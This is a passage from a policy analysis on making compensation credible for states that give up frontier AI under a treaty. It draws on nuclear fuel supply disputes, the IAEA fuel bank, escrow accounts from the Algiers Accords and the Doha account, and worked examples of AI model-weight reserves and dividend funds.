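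The drafters of Part XI foresaw this problem and required miners to value dealings with related companies at arm's length, meaning at the price unrelated companies would have agreed on. If one firm both mined the nodules and refined the metals, at least a quarter of its net proceeds counted as income from mining. An AI treaty would need similar rules. It could avoid part of the problem by taking a share of revenue, as the seabed royalty did. In the example, 2.5% of revenue would yield 1 billion at first and 10 billion later, regardless of the licence fees. A developer could still reduce its reported AI revenue, for instance by including the model free with a phone or an office program.

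Growth in the payment also causes a problem, because protecting a larger payment requires a higher chance of a successful restart. In the first section's example, a 10% chance was enough to protect a payment of 10. If the payment grows to 50 while the provider's stakes remain the same, the chance has to be 50%.

Shares partly avoid this, because ownership changes hands at the start. Recipients would get $20 billion worth of shares on the first day and would not have to ask for the money again each year. A provider that wanted the shares back would have to seize property, which is more visible than failing to pay and would alarm other investors.

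It could do so quietly, however. Suppose the developer has 100 shares, each worth 2 billion dollars, and the recipients own 10. If it sells another 100 at the full price, the company is worth 400 billion dollars and the recipients' 5% is still worth 20 billion. But if it gives the new shares to a related company for nothing, the recipients' 5% is worth only 10 billion. The developer can also stop paying dividends, which matters less if the recipients can sell their shares, or license its next model to a new company in which they own nothing.

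Company law protects shareholders against some of this, and the treaty could add a right to receive a proportional part of any new share issue. Giving the recipients the same kind of shares as everyone else would help even more, because a government that cut their dividends would also cut those of its own pension funds. This protection would fail if the government nationalised the developer and set the compensation itself. It would not exist under a plan such as MAGIC if the single international laboratory had no shareholders.

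### The fund and the "AI Growth Bond"

Dennis and colleagues discuss several ways to move AI profits across borders. A government could tax AI companies and increase its foreign aid, but they point out that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Under another proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would promise to donate part of any future profits above a very high threshold. A company that promises early gives up little at the time, and Dennis and colleagues think it would be more likely to keep its promise if that promise were legally binding from the start.

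OpenAI's history suggests why. When it began taking outside investment, it capped investors' returns, and everything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. When Dennis and colleagues wrote, OpenAI was reportedly planning to drop this model to attract investors. It did so in October 2025, and the non-profit received about 26% of the shares in an ordinary profit-making company. The non-profit is better off under the new arrangement if OpenAI never earns enough to reach the old caps, but it has given up most of the enormous profits for which the caps were designed, should AI produce them. As with Part XI, the people whose capital the enterprise needed got better terms before any of the promised money was due.

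A multilateral fund could instead own shares from the beginning. Dennis and colleagues describe an international version of an "AI Growth Bond", in which a public body or group of governments would acquire shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund would gain value as AI companies did, and so presumably as AI disrupted economies. It would therefore be a form of insurance for countries harmed by the disruption.

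Holding shares across the supply chain would also help renouncing states if a developer shifted its profits to a chip maker or a cloud company. A fund with shares in all three would lose much less than one with shares only in the developer. The ozone fund's voting rule, which requires a majority of each group for any decision, would also suit such a fund. It would prevent providers from changing the dividend formula alone and recipients from spending the capital alone in a good year.

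Someone has to pay for the shares, though. If renouncing states bought them at the market price, they would get only what any investor gets, and they could have done that without giving up their programmes. The fund compensates them only if the provider or its companies contribute the shares free or at a discount. Dennis and colleagues warn that directors' duties to existing shareholders may legally prevent them from giving profits away. A provider government could buy shares and hand them over, but its parliament would have to approve the cost, though only once rather than every year.

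The fund would also change its members' incentives. A renouncing state with a large stake in the leading developers would lose money if it started a rival programme, which makes its own promise to give up frontier AI more believable. But it would also profit when those developers moved faster. Dennis and colleagues count support for AI progress as a benefit of the scheme, but it would be a drawback in a treaty meant to slow AI down.

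The states might sell their shares and use the proceeds to restart their programmes. The treaty could prevent this by releasing the shares over, say, ten years. But the states would then be relying again on the provider's promise to hand over the remaining shares, unless someone other than the provider held them.

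## Nuclear fuel supply: broken contracts and an international reserve

Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, has owned a reserve of enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose suppliers fail to deliver. This is a rare case of a third party holding the promised benefit itself rather than money. In the 1970s and 1980s India and Iran had only treaties and contracts to secure foreign fuel, and neither received all the fuel it expected.

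### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should keep nuclear weapons technology away from states that did not already have it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Some had leverage, since US intelligence had estimated in 1958 that several could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised their draft from the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in June 1968.

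The main concession on technology was Article IV. All parties "undertake to facilitate", and have the right to take part in, the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Under Article III, inspections must also avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development.

Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* describes the prevailing reading of the treaty as a "fundamental bargain", in which the nuclear powers share peaceful technology and move towards disarmament while other states forgo nuclear weapons. Dane Swango rejected that reading in 2014. He argued that the United States had not committed itself, by accepting the treaty, to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons. It was also willing to share technology with some states that stayed outside the treaty, so its help can hardly have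 been given in exchange for renunciation.

Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential to winning over the countries that the treaty would require to give something up. They point out that Swango himself describes non-aligned states and American and Soviet allies insisting on something in exchange. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a promise can be necessary to get a treaty signed without obliging anyone to deliver anything in particular. Swango is writing about what Washington thought it owed, and Stafford and Trager about what other governments demanded before they would sign.

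Article IV is that kind of promise, since it names no quantity, price or supplier. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing "Rights" Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* argues that it leaves suppliers discretion, and on that ground defends President Bush's 2004 policy of refusing to sell enrichment equipment to any country without a working enrichment plant. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* describes the American position that any right to benefits also depends on meeting the treaty's non-proliferation duties.

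Gibbons (2020), in *Supply to Deny*, found that after India's nuclear test in 1974, most major nuclear suppliers made their help conditional on recipients joining non-proliferation agreements, and that the prospect of help persuaded some states to join.

States that gave up the bomb kept much of their leverage, because peaceful nuclear work trains the people and builds the industry that a weapons programme would need. Stafford and Trager cite a 2004 UN report that found at least 40 countries could build nuclear weapons at fairly short notice if the Non-Proliferation Treaty no longer restrained them. The treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice. States that gave up frontier AI would keep much less leverage under a treaty that closed their laboratories and left them with online access.

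### Tarapur: a 30-year contract and a new law

India never joined the NPT, so its claim to fuel rested on a 1963 agreement with the United States. The United States promised to supply all the enriched uranium that two American-built reactors at Tarapur would need for 30 years. India agreed to use only American fuel there and to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to reveal any diversion to weapons. It also agreed not to reprocess the used fuel, a step that yields plutonium, without American consent.

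In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful, using plutonium from a different reactor. Congress responded in March 1978 with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. Under the Act, a country without recognised nuclear weapons could receive American nuclear fuel only if it accepted safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. India refused until the nuclear powers did the same. The Act allowed a grace period by applying the condition only to export applications filed after 10 September 1979 or with a first shipment due after 10 March 1980.

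Two applications for Tarapur were submitted before the September deadline, but American officials processed them slowly and no uranium had left by March. On 16 May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses exports, concluded that the new condition applied. The State Department disagreed, because both first shipments had reasonably been expected before the deadline. Carter (1980), in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, sided with the State Department and authorised the export of 39,718 kilograms. Congress could still stop the export if both houses objected. The House objected, but the Senate allowed the export by 48 votes to 46, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

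One reason the promise nearly failed is that every shipment needed a new licence. Each of these bodies could refuse a shipment without taking responsibility for ending the agreement. If the law had made delivery the default, opponents would have had to win an argument for stopping it.

India argued that a domestic law could not apply retroactively to an agreement already in force with the status of a treaty. Its foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, made this case in *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981), a debate in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. American negotiators answered that their existing law bound them. India had the stronger argument, because international law generally doesn't accept a state's own legislation as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty. Washington also couldn't easily blame India for breaking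 the contract first, because Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, had told a US Senate hearing in June 1980 that India had met its obligations under the 1963 agreement.

Uncertainty about future shipments hurt Tarapur's operation even while fuel was still arriving. According to State Department evidence to the same hearing, the plant's operators were loading fewer new fuel assemblies than they should, largely because they did not know when more would come, and output had dropped to about 70% of the design level. But the commission's staff calculated in January 1980 that the reactors would not need another shipment until February 1982, so a fairly modest stock gave India two years to negotiate.

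India also had unusual leverage because of the fuel the United States had already delivered. Tarapur had received more than 200 tons of it, and India indicated that it would keep its promises about that fuel only while deliveries continued. Christopher feared that India would reprocess the fuel, withdraw from the safeguards agreement and disregard the American veto on transferring the material to other countries. Carter cited the same danger as a reason for approving the exports. India's leverage grew with each delivery, unlike the recipient's leverage in the first section's worked example, which halves every year.

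It did not save the agreement. By late April 1981 the shipment due for 1979 had arrived, but the one for 1980 had not. Rao told parliament that some delays had been so long that they "almost amount to default". At talks that month the Americans gave no hope of further fuel and suggested ending the agreement amicably.

India and the United States settled the dispute by changing the supplier. Rao (1982) told the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, that the United States had proposed in July 1982 that France take over. French fuel arrived in May 1983. Sarkar, in *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"*, traces the idea to late 1979, when Washington was looking for a supplier that was neither American nor Soviet. India got its fuel, the safeguards at Tarapur continued, and the United States did not have to waive its own law. This was possible only because another country could enrich uranium and had looser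 rules.

India was more careful the next time. The *Official Text of India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Part I* (2008) bases India's acceptance of inspections on access to fuel from companies in several nations and on support for a strategic reserve that would cover the lifetime of its reactors. It also lets India take "corrective measures" if foreign supply fails, but does not define them.

### Eurodif: a stake in the plant, but no uranium

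Iran tried to secure its fuel supply by owning part of an enrichment plant. France had founded Eurodif with several European partners in 1973 to build the plant at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley. Sweden soon pulled out, and Iran took its place in 1975. Iran held 40% of Sofidif, a Franco-Iranian company that held 25% of Eurodif, giving Iran an indirect stake of 10%. The Shah's government lent $1 billion towards the plant and acquired the right to buy 10% of its output.

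After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the nuclear programme, stopped paying Eurodif and asked for the loan back. Eurodif claimed damages for the cancelled orders and asked French courts to freeze the money owed to Iran as security. Iran pleaded sovereign immunity, the rule that normally protects a state's property from foreign courts. In 1984 France's highest civil court held that immunity did not automatically protect money tied to the same commercial venture as the claim. France began repaying the loan in 1986, while Lebanese groups allied to Iran were holding French hostages. People still argue about how closely the repayment was connected to the hostages.

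Iran later revived its nuclear programme and wanted the uranium. France replied that the supply contract had expired in 1990. Under a settlement at the end of 1991, France's repayments came to about 1.6 billion dollars, including interest. Iran kept its indirect stake but had no right to enriched uranium, and it never received any from the plant. Adjusted for US inflation, the repayments covered perhaps two-thirds of what Iran had lent.

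Because Iran cancelled first, Eurodif is weaker evidence of a provider's bad faith than Iranian officials have since claimed. It does show the limits of ownership. Iran's shares and loan gave it a financial claim, which it eventually largely recovered, but the plant and the judges were in France. A renouncing state with shares in an AI developer would be in much the same position. It might receive dividends for decades without ever being entitled to use a model.

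### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, offered 50 million dollars from the investor Warren Buffett for an international fuel bank if IAEA members contributed another 100 million. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves NTI-supported fuel bank* (2010) lists 50 million from the United States, about 32 million from the European Union, 10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and 5 million from Norway. The IAEA's board approved the plan in December 2010, but the agency did not agree terms with Kazakhstan until 2015. The last of the uranium arrived in December 2019, thirteen years after the offer.

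The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which can fuel a power station but would need much further enrichment for use in a bomb. Jawerth, in *Fully Stocked and Operational*, equates this to one full load for a typical large reactor, or three of the partial reloads that keep one running. The donors' 150 million dollars should cover set-up and running costs until 2036. The reserve is small compared with the commercial market, which Rauf (2015) noted supplied more than 380 reloads a year, so the bank could replace less than 1% of a year's supply.

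The IAEA owns the uranium outright. Kazakhstan leases it the building for one euro a year and is responsible for security. A country can buy from the bank if it meets these conditions, which the board set in advance:

- something has disrupted the fuel supply to one of its power plants
- it cannot get fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way
- it has accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities and is complying with them, with no safeguards question about it before the board
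- it has signed a supply agreement and paid the full cost of replacing what it takes

The buyer must also use the uranium only at the plant that lost its supply, and may not enrich or re-export it without the IAEA's agreement.

The plant that stores the uranium said that nobody had asked for any of it since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, which cites a report by the Kazakh news agency Kazinform. Nobody therefore knows how the bank would perform in a real dispute. The lack of requests doesn't prove that the bank has failed, because the IAEA designed it for rare use, and a reserve can discourage a supplier from cutting off a customer just by making the cutoff less effective.

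The bank would not have helped India or Iran. India had not accepted safeguards on all its facilities, which is why the United States stopped supplying it, and the bank's rules would have excluded it for the same reason. Iran had no working power reactor during its dispute with Eurodif, so it had no fuel supply to disrupt. More recently, the board's long-running inquiries into its nuclear work would have made it ineligible. The bank protects a country in good standing against a commercial failure or an arbitrary supplier, but it gives little protection when the dispute is about whether the country is in good standing.

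Another weakness Rauf describes is that some supplier states wanted the IAEA to need their consent before passing on uranium they had sold it. The IAEA's secretariat objected that a reserve that depended on suppliers' permission would provide no assurance, and it insisted on buying only uranium free of such conditions. Russia had already shown that a supplier could agree to give up this control. It keeps title to a separate reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, but has authorised the IAEA in advance to transfer the uranium to countries that qualify.

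A country that received the uranium would still need a company to make it into fuel rods for its reactor. Few companies can do this, and Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency, pointed out that there was no guarantee that any would agree.

### Why some states distrusted it

Some early proposals for the fuel bank would have required recipients to give up enriching uranium. Many developing countries objected, and suspicion remained even after that condition was dropped. Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* that the final document includes an explicit assurance that a right to fuel from the bank "shall not require giving up the right" to a national fuel cycle.

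The vote on the new bank was 28 to none. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan was absent. Although no country voted against the bank, none of the eight that had voted against the Angarsk reserve a year earlier voted for it, according to Horner's list of the votes. Four of the eight abstained, Pakistan was the fifth, and the other three had left the board.

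Argentina and Brazil doubted the fuel banks because they had their own enrichment programmes to protect. Khaled Toukan, the head of Jordan's atomic energy commission, feared that richer countries would use the banks to press developing ones into giving up their treaty rights, whatever the documents promised. Toukan (2012), in *Proceed, but with caution*, still thought the banks deserved a chance. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *For a fuel bank, fairness is paramount* called the concept discriminatory because it disregarded how long most countries had already kept their side of the NPT. Others had hoped for cheap fuel and were disappointed to learn that they would pay the market price, according to the Bulletin's *Despite qualms, fuel banks hold promise*.

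These objections matter for AI because the fuel bank won approval only after its supporters stopped asking countries to give up any rights. The bank therefore insures countries that still have all their rights. An AI reserve would have to satisfy countries that had given up frontier AI, and they would have more to fear if it failed.

### From uranium to AI

The closest existing proposal concerns chips. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests an international AI agency that would both promote access to AI and check that countries regulate it safely. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. Suppliers have sold nuclear fuel on similar terms since the 1970s, and the weakness is the same. Exporters could tighten the standards after a country has joined and depends on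 their chips, as Congress did with India's nuclear fuel in 1978.

A state whose AI supply was cut off might also struggle to find a replacement supplier, as France was in the nuclear case. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each item that the main group of nuclear exporters controls, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. A reserve would therefore be more valuable for AI than for uranium. How an AI reserve might work has to be inferred from the nuclear case.

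An AI reserve would most obviously store a model's weights. Unlike uranium, weights aren't used up, and one set could serve every renouncing state at once. The uranium bank in Kazakhstan could fuel a single large reactor for about three years before running out.

But a stored model loses value as newer ones come out, whereas uranium keeps for many years in its cylinders. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's value relative to the newest one halves every year, and that the provider deposits its latest model every six months. A cut-off might come just after a deposit or just before the next one was due.

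| Time since the provider stopped | Uranium for one reactor | Model deposited just before the cut-off | Model deposited six months before |
|---|---|---|---|
| at once | full supply | 100% of the newest model's value | 71% |
| 1 year | full supply | 50% | 35% |
| 2 years | full supply | 25% | 18% |
| 3 years | empty | 12.5% | 9% |

How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. A hospital that reads scans with a two-year-old model is no worse off than it was two years ago, but the same model may be nearly useless to a ministry defending its computers against attackers who have the newest models.

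Weights in custody could also discourage the provider from stopping its payments. In the first section's worked example, the provider owed 10 a year for five years and, if it looked ahead, stopped paying in year three. Suppose that the custodian releases the weights to the renouncing state after a missed payment, and that the provider would then lose 18 through lost sales and a smaller lead. Stopping in year three would save the provider 30, but it would expect to lose 30.5 (18 from the release and 12.5 from the state's attempt to restart). The provider therefore does better to pay in year three, and also in every other year. The state then collects all 50, more than the 40 that its own programme is worth, so it has a reason to sign.

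This works only if the provider keeps the deposits up to date. Suppose it deposits one model at the start and nothing afterwards, and the loss it would suffer from that model's release halves each year. That loss falls from 18 to 4.5 by year three, and the provider then stops paying, just as it did without the reserve. A missed deposit would therefore have to trigger a release, just as a missed payment would. Someone would also have to test each deposit, because a provider could hand over a weaker model than the one it was selling.

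### Why a custodian might have to run the model itself

Releasing a model's weights is much harder to undo than releasing uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium and check that it is still where it should be. A government that has received a set of weights can copy them in secret, and nobody can be sure afterwards that every copy is gone. The government could also remove the model's safeguards by training it further. If the model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, a release triggered by one payment dispute might permanently spread the abilities the treaty was meant to contain.

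A custodian would know this and might refuse to release anything, whatever the rules required. If the provider foresaw this and put the chance of a release at one half, its loss from a release would have to be 36 instead of 18 for the threat to have the same effect. The custodian would find the most capable models hardest to release, so the threat would be weakest for the models that renouncing states most wanted.

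A safer arrangement is for the custodian to keep the weights and run the model for the states that have lost access, refusing dangerous requests. The penalty for the provider would be smaller, since it would lose some customers but not its secrets. But the custodian would become a target for intelligence services around the world. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company's security was yet likely to stop a criminal gang, let alone a state, so an international body would have had to do better than the developers.

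Running a model also takes chips and electricity, just as using uranium in a reactor takes fuel rods. Storing a model file costs almost nothing, but idle chips lose value quickly. Ten thousand chips at an assumed 30,000 dollars each would cost 300 million dollars. If they were obsolete after five years, the reserve would lose 60 million dollars a year before paying for power. In two and a half years, its losses would equal the fuel bank's entire 150 million dollars. The reserve would do better to keep the chips in use, perhaps for members' scientific research, and free them for emergencies when a provider cut a member off.

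The provider's consent is as much of a problem for AI weights as it was for uranium. An order like the American one of June 2026 could stop an international custodian's non-American staff from accessing American weights, wherever the computers were. Before any state closed its programme, the provider would have to waive the power to issue such orders in the treaty and change its own law to match. The custodian would also need to own its copy of the weights, as the IAEA owns its uranium, or hold a licence that the provider could not revoke.

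A neutral country could also hold what a renouncing state gives up. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported in June 2026 that Kazakhstan had come up as a possible custodian for Iran's uranium under a wider agreement with Washington. A renouncing state might likewise send its best chips to a neutral country, on the understanding that they would be returned if the provider defaulted. The state would retain some capacity to restart, but could not use it immediately. However, the chips would age in storage, and the state would still have to keep its engineers.

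The conditions for release would probably cause the most trouble. A provider that wants to stop will often accuse the recipient of cheating, and under rules like the fuel bank's, an unresolved question about compliance is enough to block supply. The treaty could judge each state only by the obligations it accepted when it signed, which would have protected India against the 1978 Act. It could also require the custodian to keep serving an accused state until an independent panel has ruled. That would be a serious risk with uranium, because a cheating state would keep what it had received, but a custodian that runs the AI model itself can stop the service on the day of the ruling.

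## Money held by third parties: the 1981 Algiers Accords and the 2023 Doha account

A custodian of money has an easier job than one that stores uranium or runs an AI model. In January 1981, the United States and Iran, which negotiated only through Algeria, used an escrow account to exchange 52 American hostages for billions of dollars in frozen assets. In 2023 they tried a seemingly similar arrangement with about $6 billion held in Qatar, but within a month the United States had blocked Iran's access to the account.

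### Hostages for frozen assets

Iranian militants took over the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and ten days later President Carter froze Iran's assets in American banks. By the end of 1980 both governments wanted to trade the hostages for the assets, but they faced an unusually clear commitment problem. If Iran released the hostages first, it would have no leverage to make Washington return the assets, and if Washington returned the assets first, Iran could still keep the hostages.

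Algeria wrote up the solution in the Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), the main text of the Algiers Accords. The exchange had four steps:

1. The two governments chose a central bank to hold the assets, in an account in the name of Algeria's central bank.
2. The United States moved the frozen assets into that account.
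3. Algeria certified that the 52 hostages had safely left Iran.
4. Algeria's central bank ordered the immediate release of the assets.

Until Algeria issued its certificate, either side could call off the deal on 72 hours' notice. The rules specified where the assets would go if one did.

| What happens | Where the assets go |
|---|---|
| Algeria certifies the departure, and nobody has given notice | released under the deal |
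| The United States gives notice, but Algeria certifies the departure within 72 hours | released under the deal |
| The United States gives notice, and 72 hours pass without a certificate | back to the United States |
| Iran gives notice | back to the United States |

The second row matters most because it let Iran earn the money even after an American cancellation, as long as it released the hostages within three days. Otherwise, Washington could have cancelled while the hostages' plane was on its way out of Iran. The terms in the last two rows protected the United States, which could deposit the money first and risk little more than a short delay.

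On 20 January 1981 the United States moved the assets, including gold bullion, to an account at the Bank of England (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1986). The hostages left Iran the same day. The deposit was about $8 billion, though a large part of it went to pay off Iran's bank loans rather than to Tehran.

### The Security Account

A second escrow account under the same Accords lasted much longer and is closer to the AI bargain, because one side would owe money for years after the other had given up its leverage. American companies and citizens had billions of dollars in claims against Iran, and some had court orders tying up Iranian property. The United States agreed to cancel those orders and send the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. In return, it wanted to be sure Iran would pay whatever the tribunal awarded.

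The money came from Iranian deposits in banks inside the United States. Half of each transfer would go to Iran and half into the Security Account, until the account held 1 billion dollars. Whenever the balance fell below 500 million dollars, Iran had to restore it promptly to at least that level. This duty lasts until the tribunal's president certifies that Iran has satisfied every award, and Iran then receives whatever is left. A Dutch institution, N.V. Settlement Bank, kept the account in the name of Algeria's central bank. An agreement in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1981), gave the Settlement Bank immunity from the contracting states' courts while it did this work.

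The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) records the account's later history. In August 1981 the United States transferred about 2 billion dollars, of which 1 billion went into the account and the rest to Iran. Awards often pushed the balance below the minimum, and for many years Iran topped it up. On 5 November 1992 some large awards reduced the balance to 253.6 million dollars, and this time Iran did not restore it. By then the account had paid out at least 746 million dollars of its opening sum, plus everything Iran had added.

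The United States complained to the tribunal in 1993. Iran answered that only two private claims were still pending, worth at most 62 million dollars before interest, so a guarantee of 500 million dollars was absurd. It also pointed to lower oil prices and its long war with Iraq. The United States replied that the Accords named a fixed sum so that nobody would have to guess what the pending claims were worth. It added that those claims came to more than 500 million dollars anyway if its own counterclaim in another case was included.

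In December 2000, after seven years of litigation, the tribunal agreed with the United States but gave it nothing it could collect. It found that the text was unambiguous and that Iran had been in breach since late 1992. It declined to order Iran to refill the account because it expected Iran to comply. It also rejected an American request to pay any future debts to Iran into the account until the balance was back at 500 million.

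Iran's argument about the size of the guarantee had some merit, and the claimants seem to have been paid. One of the Iranian arbitrators wrote that Iran had so far paid every award promptly out of the account, and praised its "twenty years of promise-keeping". Iran also pledged at the hearing to add money if an award exceeded the balance. But the United States had asked for a funded account so that it would not have to rely on Iran's pledges.

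Other parts of the Accords had no money behind them. The United States had promised to revoke its trade sanctions, to stay out of Iran's internal affairs and to help Iran recover property from the former Shah's family. In the refilling case, Iran accused the United States of breaking all three promises, and the United States denied it. The escrow exchange had taken a day, but the two governments were still arguing about these other promises nearly two decades later.

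### Six billion dollars in Doha

In September 2023 Iran released five American detainees and the United States released five Iranians. According to a memo by House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2023), the Biden administration waived sanctions as part of the deal so that 6 billion dollars of Iranian money could move from South Korea, through Europe, to Qatar. South Korea had paid the money for Iranian oil. The law firm Katten's *Humanitarian channel in Qatar to administer $6 billion in funds transferred* describes this as a move from one restricted account to another. Iran could use the money only for food, agricultural goods, medicine and medical devices, and none of it could go to Iran's government or to Iranian companies. When OFAC, the US Treasury office that runs sanctions, announced the arrangement on 18 September, it said the arrangement lifted no sanctions.

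Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel on 7 October. Five days later, and 24 days after the announcement, the deputy treasury secretary told House Democrats that the United States and Qatar had reached a "quiet understanding" not to move the money (Chalfant, 2023, *U.S., Qatar agree not to release $6 billion to Iran*). That day, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said of the funds that "we retain the right to freeze them". Senator Grassley (2023) quoted the remark in a letter to Blinken asking what the oversight consisted of.

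Iran owned the money, and banks in Qatar held it in accounts that Qatar's central bank supervised. American law had not frozen it, according to Katten. But the United States decided which payments a bank could make without risking American sanctions, so in practice Iran needed American permission to spend anything. Qatar describes itself as a neutral mediator that only carries out what both governments agree, according to The New Arab's *The story of Iran's $6 billion frozen in Qatar, explained amid uncertainty* (2026). Requiring both to agree lets either government block a payment, but that power was of no use to Iran, because the money was its own. Since the understanding was a quiet one, Iran also had no published order to challenge.

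It is debatable whether this broke a promise. The United States had never offered unconditional access, and it could fairly say that the Hamas attack had changed the situation. But Iran had already freed its prisoners and could not take them back. A crisis three weeks after the 1981 hostage exchange would not have affected that deal, because the custodian no longer held the money.

Three years later, the $6 billion is apparently still in Doha. An interim deal in June 2026 required Iran to dilute its enriched uranium and the United States to waive sanctions, according to PBS's *Trump says Iran has requested a meeting with U.S.* Around the same time, The News International's *US, Qatar weigh releasing billions in frozen cash to Iran* (2026) described a plan to let Iran spend the money on food, medicine and other humanitarian goods. Iran's president said on 29 June that Qatar would release the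 money (Al Arabiya, *Iran's president says $6 billion of Iranian assets in Qatar to be released*, 2026). The next day, Qatar's foreign ministry said that none of it had reached Tehran and that its release depended on the talks.

President Trump wanted Iran to spend the money on American goods, and the United States has discussed using some Iranian assets to compensate Gulf states for war damage, according to The New Arab. In late October i24NEWS (2026) reported a Qatari proposal to ease sanctions and unfreeze some Iranian funds in return for steps on Iran's nuclear programme. On 10 November Qatar reported progress but would not predict when an agreement might come, according to Xinhua's *Qatar reports progress in U.S.-Iran negotiations* (2026). Iran is therefore negotiating over its uranium partly to get money that it had already released prisoners to obtain.

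### What makes escrow useful

The deposit has to exist when the parties sign. In 1981 the gold and bank balances already existed, and the United States only had to move them. A provider of AI benefits could likewise deposit cash, gold, other countries' bonds or shares in its AI companies, but it can't deposit future profits or models that haven't been trained yet.

The provider must also be unable to command the custodian. This matters more the longer the custodian holds the money. The Bank of England belonged to one of America's closest allies, but it held the hostage money only briefly. A custodian that backs an AI dividend would have to withstand pressure for decades. The Security Account is a better model for this because it was set up with legal immunity and in a third state's name.

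If the United States is the provider, dollars are a poor deposit wherever the custodian is, because banks settle most large dollar payments through New York, where American authorities can block them. Gold in the custodian's own vault would be safer. As with stored AI models, the provider would first have to change its own law, here to exempt the account from sanctions. OFAC's 2023 notice instead left every sanction in place.

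Someone has to decide when to release the money, and the condition for release should be easy to verify. In 1981, Algeria had to confirm only that the 52 American hostages had safely left Iran. Checking whether a payment arrived by its due date is about as easy. It is much harder to judge the conduct of the renouncing state. Inspectors can count chips as they leave the country, but they may never find a secret training run.

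An AI treaty could therefore require the custodian to pay whenever the provider misses a payment and, as with a reserve of AI models, have an independent panel judge accusations of cheating. Paying out one year's dividend at a time, instead of the whole deposit, would limit what a cheating state could collect before the panel ruled.

Finally, the deposit needs a refill rule with a consequence for breaking it. Iran had a clear duty to refill the Security Account, but the tribunal imposed no penalty when Iran ignored that duty. Under an AI treaty, a provider's failure to refill the deposit could free the renouncing state from its own obligations. The state could also divert money it owes the provider, perhaps for chips or cloud computing, into the deposit. The United States and Iran agreed to something like this in 1996, when part of an American settlement payment to Iran went into the Security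 Account.

The required balance should depend on how much the provider still owes, or the provider will eventually complain, as Iran did, that the guarantee is too large. The tribunal noted that the two governments could have agreed to a guarantee that shrank over time but had not. A simple rule would be to hold the next three years' payments, or all remaining payments if fewer than three are left. If the payments grew, the balance would have to grow too, because a reserve of 30 covers three annual payments of 10 but only about seven months of a dividend of 50 a year.

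### A reserve of 30

In the first section's worked example, a provider that looked ahead paid 10 a year for only two of the five years it owed. Now suppose the provider deposits 30 with a custodian at the start. The custodian pays the state 10 whenever the provider misses a payment, and returns any unused money to the provider after year five.

The provider misses its first payment, so the custodian pays 10 and has 20 left. The table shows how the balance at the end of each year depends on what the provider does next. For simplicity, the required balance stays at 30.

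| Year | Provider never pays again | Provider resumes payments but need not refill | Provider resumes payments and refills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 0, and the state gets nothing that year | 20 | 30 |

After one missed payment, the reserve protects the state against two more, or three if it is refilled. This difference is small, but it would add up in a longer deal. A provider that skipped every other payment would empty an unrefilled reserve in year five.

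A provider that has decided to stop for good will not refill the reserve either. The state then collects 30 in all, less than the 40 that its own programme was worth. The refill rule still helps, because the state learns early that something is wrong. If the state waits until the reserve is empty, it tries to restart in year four, when its chance of success is 6.25%. If it treats the missed refill in year two as a breach, its chance is still 25%, and the custodian holds another 20 for it.

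This may be enough to keep the provider paying. If it stops in year three, it saves 30 in payments but loses the 30 in the reserve. It also risks another 12.5 if the state tries to restart at once, or 6.25 if the state waits a year for the missed refill. The provider also loses by stopping in any other year, so it pays all 50 and gets its deposit back. This works only if the custodian keeps paying a state that restarts because of the default. The treaty would have to require this, since the provider would argue that a state with a frontier programme is no longer owed anything.

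A provider that keeps its word pays little for this protection. If the deposit could have earned 4% elsewhere, the provider gives up 1.2 a year if the money sits idle, and nothing if the custodian invests it equally well. Interest on the Security Account went into a separate account that Iran could use to refill the original, and interest on an AI reserve could be handled the same way.

### Wealth that does not exist yet

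A provider could also deposit enough for the interest to cover all future payments. At 4% interest, a deposit of 250 yields 10 a year indefinitely. This is feasible for a modest fixed dividend, but many AI bargains promise a share of wealth that advanced AI might create later. As Forethought puts it, "Escrow can't hold wealth you don't have yet." Forethought was writing about private contracts over future income, which it doubted arbitrators could enforce without courts. The objection is at least as serious for states, because no court above them has the power to collect.

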